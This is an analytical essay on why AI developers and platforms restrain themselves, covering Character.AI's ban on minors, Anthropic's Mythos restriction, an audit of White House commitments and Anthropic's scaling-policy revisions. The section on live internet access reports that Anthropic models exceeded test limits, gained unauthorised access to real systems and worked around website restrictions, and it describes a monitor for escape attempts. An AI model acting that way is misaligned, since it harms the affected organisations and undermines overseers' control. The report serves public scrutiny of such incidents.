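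The ban probably hurt the company's business more than the Sora pause hurt OpenAI's, because it took away the core of the service for a whole age group. Teenagers could still use other features, such as "Stories". The lost revenue is hard to estimate because the service is mostly free. The company may have lost few subscriptions but a lot of usage, which also matters to investors.

The ban could work only if Character.AI knew which users were under 18. While the company was still preparing the change, Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, wrote that users typed in their own date of birth and could easily enter a false one. Character.AI promised new age checks. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how these would work, although child safety advocates praised the ban.

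A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some teenagers might harm themselves when they lost their chatbots, and asked the state to issue a public warning, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The company phased the ban in slowly. Some of the time between announcement and enforcement was probably justified, because sudden enforcement carried a risk that deleting a stolen photograph does not.

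The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, called the ban "a bold step forward" and hoped it would raise the bar for other companies. Legal defence is the obvious alternative explanation. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports that the decision followed growing pressure from lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits". A ban could not undo the claims already in court, but it reduced the chance of new ones. The company knew the essential facts of Setzer's case a year earlier, so the delay fits legal defence better than a sudden change of principle.

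### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Willison (2026) explained that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic gave access to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations so they could search their own products for weaknesses. It called the programme Project Glasswing and backed it with up to $100 million in usage credits for its models.

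Anthropic based the decision on its own tests, not on an attack. In those tests, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The restriction applied from the day of the announcement, so there was no delay to measure.

Whether the danger justified the restriction depends on how much better the model was than its predecessors. An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, assesses these two skills separately.

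For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks.

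The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Across 21 organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a code library that experts and AI tools had already examined heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, however, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers.

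Epoch AI concludes that the capabilities were more than hype. If anyone could have used them, software makers would probably have had to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

This weakens the suspicion that the restriction was only marketing, but doesn't remove it. A warning that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises the model, and a company can exaggerate a real danger. Rob Wiblin described the model in alarming terms in a video days after its announcement, but later put himself at "50/50" on whether he and others had overstated its abilities (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

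Limited computing capacity is another possible motive. A large new model is expensive to run, and a company without enough chips to serve every customer might prefer to cite safety as its reason for limiting access. But the way Anthropic ended the restriction suggests that capacity was not the only reason. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted, according to mythos.one, a personal website that collects public information about the models. A chip shortage would not explain sorting requests by risk, though it could have influenced the release date.

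The general release was also consistent with what Anthropic had announced in April. It did not plan to sell Mythos Preview, but it wanted customers eventually to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", in a statement that WaveSpeedAI quotes. Nine weeks later it replaced a limit on who could use such a model with a limit on what most users could do with it. Competition may have hurried the change, since OpenAI had meanwhile launched GPT-5.5. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic released Fable 5 because the safeguards were ready or because of commercial pressure.

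The restriction probably cost Anthropic more than the Sora pause cost OpenAI. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its most capable model, on top of the credits. But it kept selling its other models, and the credits were for its own computing, which probably cost it less than their face value. Large companies could also try early a product they might later buy.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, doubted that such restrictions could achieve much for long, because open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, were improving quickly. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren took this to mean the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep these capabilities from malicious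 users. If he is right, the nine weeks were useful only to the extent that software companies used them to fix flaws.

### Live internet access in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's next restriction applied to its own research. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*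 (2026) notes that this was the institute's standard practice at the time but no longer is.

Anthropic first tightened its controls. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training and moved teams to security work.

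On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, or taken other actions it should not have. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier ones, but it still cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be confident of controlling its agents.

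The response looks immediate because the public learned of these cases and the suspension on the same day. The 71 days since the July disclosure are a fairer measure, but still exclude the time Anthropic took to notice the problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) dates one of the serious cases to January. Anthropic's first search missed that case, and the company later searched about 481 million transcripts for others.

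Internal evaluations earn no revenue, so the suspension cost Anthropic few sales, if any. But evaluations without live websites may predict less accurately how an agent will behave on them. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that such tests inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy.

Anthropic presents the October disclosure as part of an effort to report more often on how its models behave. A sceptic could reply that it had just briefed the White House on incidents involving government websites and needed to show that it had acted. The suspension applied to tests, while agents that search the web and operate computers remained central to the company's business. But according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, Anthropic admitted that its alignment training was not yet sufficient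 for those same skills. This is a damaging admission for a company that sells them, which counts against the idea that the move was mainly publicity. Still, Anthropic itself will judge when it has regained enough control to restore access.

### Comparison with the platform bans

| Restriction | Trigger | Time to restriction | Likely cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's likeness in Sora | Complaints from his daughter and estate | 16 days from launch | Very small | A pause that OpenAI could lift |
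| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors | Lawsuits over deaths and other harm | About a year from the first suit over Setzer | Probably large for the company | In force from 25 November 2025 |
| Limited access to Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own tests | None, as it applied from the announcement | Nine weeks of general sales, plus credits | General release of a similar model with safeguards |
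| No live internet in Anthropic's evaluations | Actions on real websites | 71 days from the first disclosure | Little revenue, but less realistic tests | To last until Anthropic is confident of control |

The Sora pause is the closest match to the bans of 2015 and 2018. A well-known family complained about specific videos, and OpenAI could satisfy the family by blocking one likeness. Character.AI's case also involved a named victim and a lawsuit, but the company moved much more slowly when the remedy was to close its main feature to minors. A publicly identifiable victim may be enough to make a company act quickly if the remedy does little harm to its business, but have much less effect otherwise.

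Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before anyone was known to have misused it, whereas Reddit, Twitter and Pornhub banned material that users had already posted. The danger was still fairly easy to demonstrate, because a software company can check whether a reported flaw is real and then fix it. Developers will find it harder to justify restricting a model over a danger that nobody can safely test this way.

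The restrictions were also easier to reverse than the platforms' removals. When Reddit closed r/deepfakes, its members scattered, and Pornhub could not expect its customers to wait while it reviewed millions of videos. A developer can still sell a model it has withheld, so withholding it may only delay much of the revenue. That may help explain why Anthropic could hold back one model for nine weeks only two months after it withdrew a much broader promise to pause.

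## Broad safety promises: scored compliance and a withdrawn pledge

Since 2023, AI developers have made many broad commitments about how they test, protect and release all their advanced models, including the promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew. These commitments are harder to check than a ban on revenge porn, because anyone can report a picture to X and time the response, but an outsider can't see how well a company guards its model weights. The best evidence comes from an audit of what 16 companies published about their commitments to the White House, and from the successive versions of Anthropic's policy.

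### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Each company promised to:

1. test its models for dangerous capabilities, using both its own staff and outsiders (a practice called red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
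3. protect unreleased model weights from thieves, including its own employees;
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, for example with watermarks;
6. publish what its models can do, where they fall short and how it tested them;
7. support research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. apply AI to major problems such as cancer and climate change, and help the public understand the technology.

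The White House set out the commitments in three pages and created no way to check whether companies kept them, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) devised their own test in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 indicators based on the original wording, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

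The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's results section gives 22.9% for the same commitment, but the average can't have been above 21%, because only five companies scored any points and none met all three indicators.

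The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. They suspect the early signers' existing practices were closer to the commitments.

Signing early didn't guarantee a good score. The start-up Inflection signed in July but scored only 37%, as low as the weakest of the September group. The other six early signers averaged 74.4%. Company size doesn't explain their lead either, because Apple and Nvidia scored much lower.

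### What the scores measured

A zero in this audit means that the researchers found no public evidence. Apart from the sixth commitment, on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would get the same score as one that left them unprotected. Withholding security details can be sensible, but at least one company published something for each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

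A point does not prove good conduct either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave such credit because the commitment was so vague that almost any constructive step could satisfy it. The vagueness also made scoring harder. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76%. The whole team then settled the rest.

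The audit also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because nobody scored AI developers this way before July 2023. King and Lenox, by contrast, had emissions figures from before and after the chemical industry adopted its code. In the audit, a company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 earned the same point as one that started because of its commitment. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway.

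### Cheap promises and profitable ones

If companies keep promises mainly when doing so costs little or helps sales, those promises should score highest. Wang and colleagues did not measure cost, so the last column of the table is a rough judgement.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence | Likely cost and commercial value |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 | Cheap, and also advertises the model |
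| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Cheap |
| List inappropriate uses | 15 of 16 | Cheap, and may help in a legal dispute |
| Red-team every type of risk listed | 2 of 16 | Expensive specialist tests |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 | Opens models to outside scrutiny |
| Run a programme against insider threats | 1 of 16 | Costly, and customers never see it |
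| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 | Fairly cheap, with little commercial value |

The scores mostly fit this pattern. Every company described its models' abilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them. But no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, though doing so could hardly have cost much. Rewards for reporting vulnerabilities are another exception. They cost a large company little and help it fix its products, yet the average score for that commitment was only 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Usefulness to the business therefore seems to predict the scores better than low cost does, though neither predicts all of them.

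Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. When a company reports its model's capabilities, it does so in public, but it can run an insider-threat programme without telling anyone. An audit of public documents will therefore find more evidence of capability reporting than of insider-threat programmes.

The highest average, 92.2%, was for watermarking and similar measures. It was inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or pictures, so they passed without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of those eight helped run an industry coalition that sets a common technical standard for labelling content. This fits the finding of Cusumano and his colleagues that restraint often works better when competitors act together.

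### The Frontier Model Forum

The six highest scorers were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Points for membership don't explain most of this gap. Members got credit for the forum's channel for sharing information about risks, but each indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points. The forum may also have helped by publishing technical guidance on how to carry out such commitments, or companies already doing this work may have been the ones that wanted to join. In the chemical industry, the companies that joined the voluntary code polluted more than average, a problem AI developers seem to have avoided. Without scores from before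 the AI developers joined, we can't tell whether membership improved them.

The evidence on information sharing is thin. All 16 companies met the indicator for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven belonged to a forum that the researchers could credit with sharing information about risks, and only nine showed that they shared information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government non-public information, through agreements that let the institute test their models.

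The audit could show that members of the Frontier Model Forum had a channel for warning one another, but not what they sent through it. Similarly, members of the terrorism database published the number of hashes but not the number of uploads they blocked.

### A new accord in September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies made another set of promises at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signers and reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

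Independent audits would address the main weakness Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, which was that nobody could verify what companies did. But the accord leaves the companies largely in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord was also only two months old at the start of December, too recent for anyone to score.

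### Anthropic's promise to pause

Most of the White House commitments asked companies to do something extra while carrying on with their business. Anthropic made a potentially far more expensive promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels".

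The policy was a series of if-then rules. Anthropic defined capability levels, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. A model that reached one of these levels needed a stricter set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, required filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

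The promise always had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many people believed the promise was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

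Anthropic did keep a substantial part of the policy. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and later reported that it could do so at reasonable cost. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) also lists some small lapses from the policy's first year, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. It responded partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were worse. That is plausible, but the change also made the deadline easier to meet.

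In the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. The audit had found evidence of an insider-threat programme only at Anthropic, so even a relatively strong performer was reducing the protection it promised.

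A stricter rule was due to apply once a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The company would then have to make a full case that it had brought the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals down to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do all of that work, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and two weeks later it rewrote the policy.

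### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause whenever the company could not keep risks acceptably low. Some of the strictest safeguards, including security strong enough to stop most state-backed hackers from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did.

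Anthropic also now publishes two new kinds of disclosure. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that the company can meet late without breaking a commitment. The Risk Report, published every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some used only internally, and explains why it went ahead with them. If part of the justification is that rivals' models are already dangerous, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

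A Risk Report needs review by outside experts only if it covers a model capable of roughly doubling the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes three situations:

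| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model at that level, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival at that level can make such a case | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

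None of these requires a delay when several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic thought a pause would do the least good in that situation, but it is also when the public might most want somebody to slow down.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to promise strong future safeguards and reserved the right to weaken them if competitors did not follow. It now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches could in theory lead to the same safeguards, but the company used to have to justify doing less, and now others have to persuade it to do more.

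Version 3.0 also no longer mentioned cyberattacks, which Anthropic had previously kept under assessment. Six weeks later, the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic's main safety policy therefore did not require its most prominent restriction that spring. This suggests that the company is willing to act on a danger it can demonstrate, but that the policy is not a reliable way to predict when it will.

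### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the changes up to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was still the latest on 2 December.

Some of these revisions strengthened oversight. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its promises don't cover. The company called this a clarification. The statement is much weaker than the original pledge because Anthropic can consider a pause and decide against it.

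The July revision reduced employees' access to the complete Risk Reports. Until then, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see them. Anthropic now has to show them to at least 200 employees, while other staff receive a version with minor cuts. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of the material. But it had relied on employees to object if the public version left out too much, and now fewer of them can check.

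Anthropic also changed how it would decide that AI had transformed AI research. Under the July wording, if its models greatly sped up the work but progress from other sources slowed, so that the overall pace stayed the same, the models would not cross the threshold on the basis of speed. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives no reason to expect sudden acceleration. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but it means that AI could be doing much more of the research before the stricter rules apply.

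### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced version 3.0. First, its tests could not reliably show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Slower laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security against state hackers "currently not possible".

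A version of the free-rider problem underlies all three. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would have paused, because it expected that keeping the promise would put it at too great a disadvantage.

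Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. In *responsible scaling policy v3* he acknowledged that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself, although it had always been able to revise the policy. According to Williams and Freund, the old rules also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

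Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it. They think the competitive problem is real, and that being honest about it is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They had already thought an actual pause was unlikely. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other frontier developer explained its decisions in such a structured way.

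They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, which might then have acted on the competitive problem. A report that admits to a high risk but justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect.

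Anthropic assessed a pause mainly by what its competitors would do next. The best answer to its argument about falling behind is that governments might also act differently if a leading developer gave up sales because it considered its own model too dangerous. Nobody can say how likely that is. In February, Anthropic judged that officials were not receptive, and its policy removed one reason for them to become receptive.

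Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments. Eleven others had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and Anthropic claims some credit because OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months of Anthropic's. But governments had also pushed for such frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed commitments that included them. If Anthropic's example did raise the industry's standards, its retreat could lower them.

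### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers wrote that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, said it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

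*AISN #86*, the center's newsletter, reported that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signers disagree about a great deal. *'Not a safe AI company'* reported that they include Nobel laureates and the entrepreneur known as Beff Jezos, a champion of faster AI development (Constantin, 2026). Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. This range of signers makes it harder to dismiss the statement as one faction's view. But several of them, including a co-founder of xAI, have founded AI companies and may gain if Anthropic's reputation suffers.

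It is fair to say that Anthropic weakened its promises about future models. The word "quietly" fits the earlier exception in the footnote better than it fits version 3.0, because Anthropic highlighted the version 3.0 change itself and published a long explanation.

The signers singled out Anthropic because, they wrote, it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Yet it had the second-highest score in the audit of White House commitments. A company that promises a lot and retreats can attract more criticism than one that never promised much, which may lead other developers to promise less. But if critics had ignored the change, Anthropic would have kept the reputation that its original promise earned without having to honour that promise.

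The criticism did not visibly hurt Anthropic with investors. The next day, the company raised more than $81 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation in the largest public offering on record.

### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic has met several of the goals in its roadmap. By early April, for example, it had launched research projects on computer security, a goal it had set in February. Launching a project is easy to promise, and the company then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

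A harder goal was for Anthropic to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the automated system's findings with those of outside testers between April and September. The goal was specific and had a deadline, so it is more informative than most of the White House commitments. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced that it had passed, which Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework".

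### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, outsiders gained more access than the policy required. In October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, would have access similar to Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow cuts. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

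In November, OpenAI described similar arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It agreed to admit METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed range of work. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements go well beyond the chemical industry's code, which let companies assess themselves. They also go further than the outside review in version 3.0, which applies only to exceptionally capable models and heavily edited reports. Anthropic's chief executive presents the access in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as a unilateral step that his company wants the law to require of everyone.

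Admitting evaluators costs a company little in lost sales, so it doesn't show that developers will accept large sacrifices. It could become expensive later if an evaluator reports something that frightens customers or regulators. The comparison with banks is also imperfect, because a bank can't send its examiners away, while a developer may be able to end or narrow the arrangement if it finds its evaluators inconvenient. How a developer responds to their first critical report will be a better test of its willingness to make sacrifices than its decision to admit them.

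### A delay without a promise

On 30 November 2026, nine months after it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model follows human intentions and values) and might extend the delay in January. He called the decision precautionary and said it was not a response to any incident.

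Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that it postponed training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also refers to the release. A company that postpones only the release can still use the finished model for its own research, whereas delaying training would slow that research too.

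The staff moves that came with the delay are hard to explain as publicity alone. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that even a short delay must be commercially ruinous.

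Anthropic never paused under its old promise, but it has now delayed a model when no promise required it to. The company decided when to start the delay and will decide when to end it. Outsiders have no published standard for judging whether it resumes too early.

Amodei also proposed a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. Maxwell and his co-authors would expect a voluntary measure to be weaker than the law. In their model, however, a company restrains itself to prevent the law, while Amodei is asking Congress to pass it.

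## Which pressures reach frontier developers

Card companies had great power over Pornhub and Civitai because those sites relied on consumers who paid by card. Frontier developers sell mostly to businesses, often through cloud companies that also own part of the developers. These cloud companies are the suppliers best placed to stop a developer, but they would lose a great deal by doing so. Governments can do more, but in 2026 the US government used its power to punish a developer for restricting the developer's own product.

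### Card payments

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its share listing. It took in $16.28 billion in the first half of the year. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% came from businesses that pay according to how much they use its models. If every card network dropped the company, it might lose most of the remaining fifth, or about $3.2 billion over six months. This estimate is rough because some small businesses probably pay for their usage by card and some subscribers pay through an app store.

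Much of the business revenue comes through Amazon and Google, which offer Anthropic's Claude models to their own cloud customers and collect the money. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* summarises a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, which put these sales at 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters estimated that the two companies keep about 16 cents of every dollar. To cut off this income, a card network would have to act against the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, whose larger customers generally pay by invoice anyway.

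OpenAI is more exposed. At the start of 2026, about 60% of its revenue came from consumers, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. By the third quarter, businesses provided just over half of its roughly $10 billion in revenue, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026). Consumers therefore still paid OpenAI nearly $5 billion that quarter, whereas Pornhub's owner earned just over $350 million from subscriptions in all of 2020.

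Losing that money would hurt OpenAI badly, but card networks have little reason to cut it off. Visa left Pornhub over allegations of illegal videos, whereas a ChatGPT subscription is a legal purchase from a well-known company. No card rule clearly covers a future model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and Visa has no staff who could judge the danger. Card companies also took no visible action over Grok, even though its harm was obvious. They might still act against a small service that sells AI pornography, because they would lose little income and avoid an embarrassing association.

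### Cloud providers and chip makers

A cloud company could stop a frontier developer much faster than a card network could, because training and running a leading model takes enormous data centres, and very few companies own them. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler days after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler was offline for about a month. A frontier developer would find it much harder to move to another host, because nobody keeps that much spare capacity.

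Anthropic's contracts show how much it depends on these suppliers. It has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business, according to Kahn. Including chip leases, its total commitments may reach $750 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion across seven contracts. The totals differ, apparently because they include different agreements, but both are many times the company's annual revenue.

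Amazon had no financial interest in Parler comparable to its interest in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, and that Anthropic had agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes that in one quarter Amazon booked more income from this investment than from its entire advertising business. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would lose a major customer, a product it resells and much of the value of its stake.

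Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial commentary by capefearadvisors, reports that nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which is also one of its investors. The earlier formula for a company's decision defined a supplier's pressure as the chance of withdrawal multiplied by the revenue at stake. For a frontier developer, the revenue at stake is very large, but the chance that a supplier withdraws over safety is probably very small.

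An investor also has more to lose from a disaster than an ordinary supplier does, so Amazon might press Anthropic to be careful. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, so Amazon would have to do this mostly in private. Anthropic also told investors that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing power, but the conflicts it describes are commercial. For example, cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms while selling AI models of their own.

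SpaceX is an unusual case because it rents computing power to Anthropic and also owns xAI, a direct competitor. It would gain something by cutting Anthropic off, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether it acted for safety or to harm a rival.

Chip makers' control over developers takes effect more slowly. Nvidia can refuse a developer's next order, but it can't switch off chips that it has already sold. It also has a financial interest in its customers' success, and announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Tully reports that Anthropic has in some cases begun to buy chips itself and install them in data centres that others operate. If Anthropic continues to do this, a cloud company's threat to withdraw will also become weaker.

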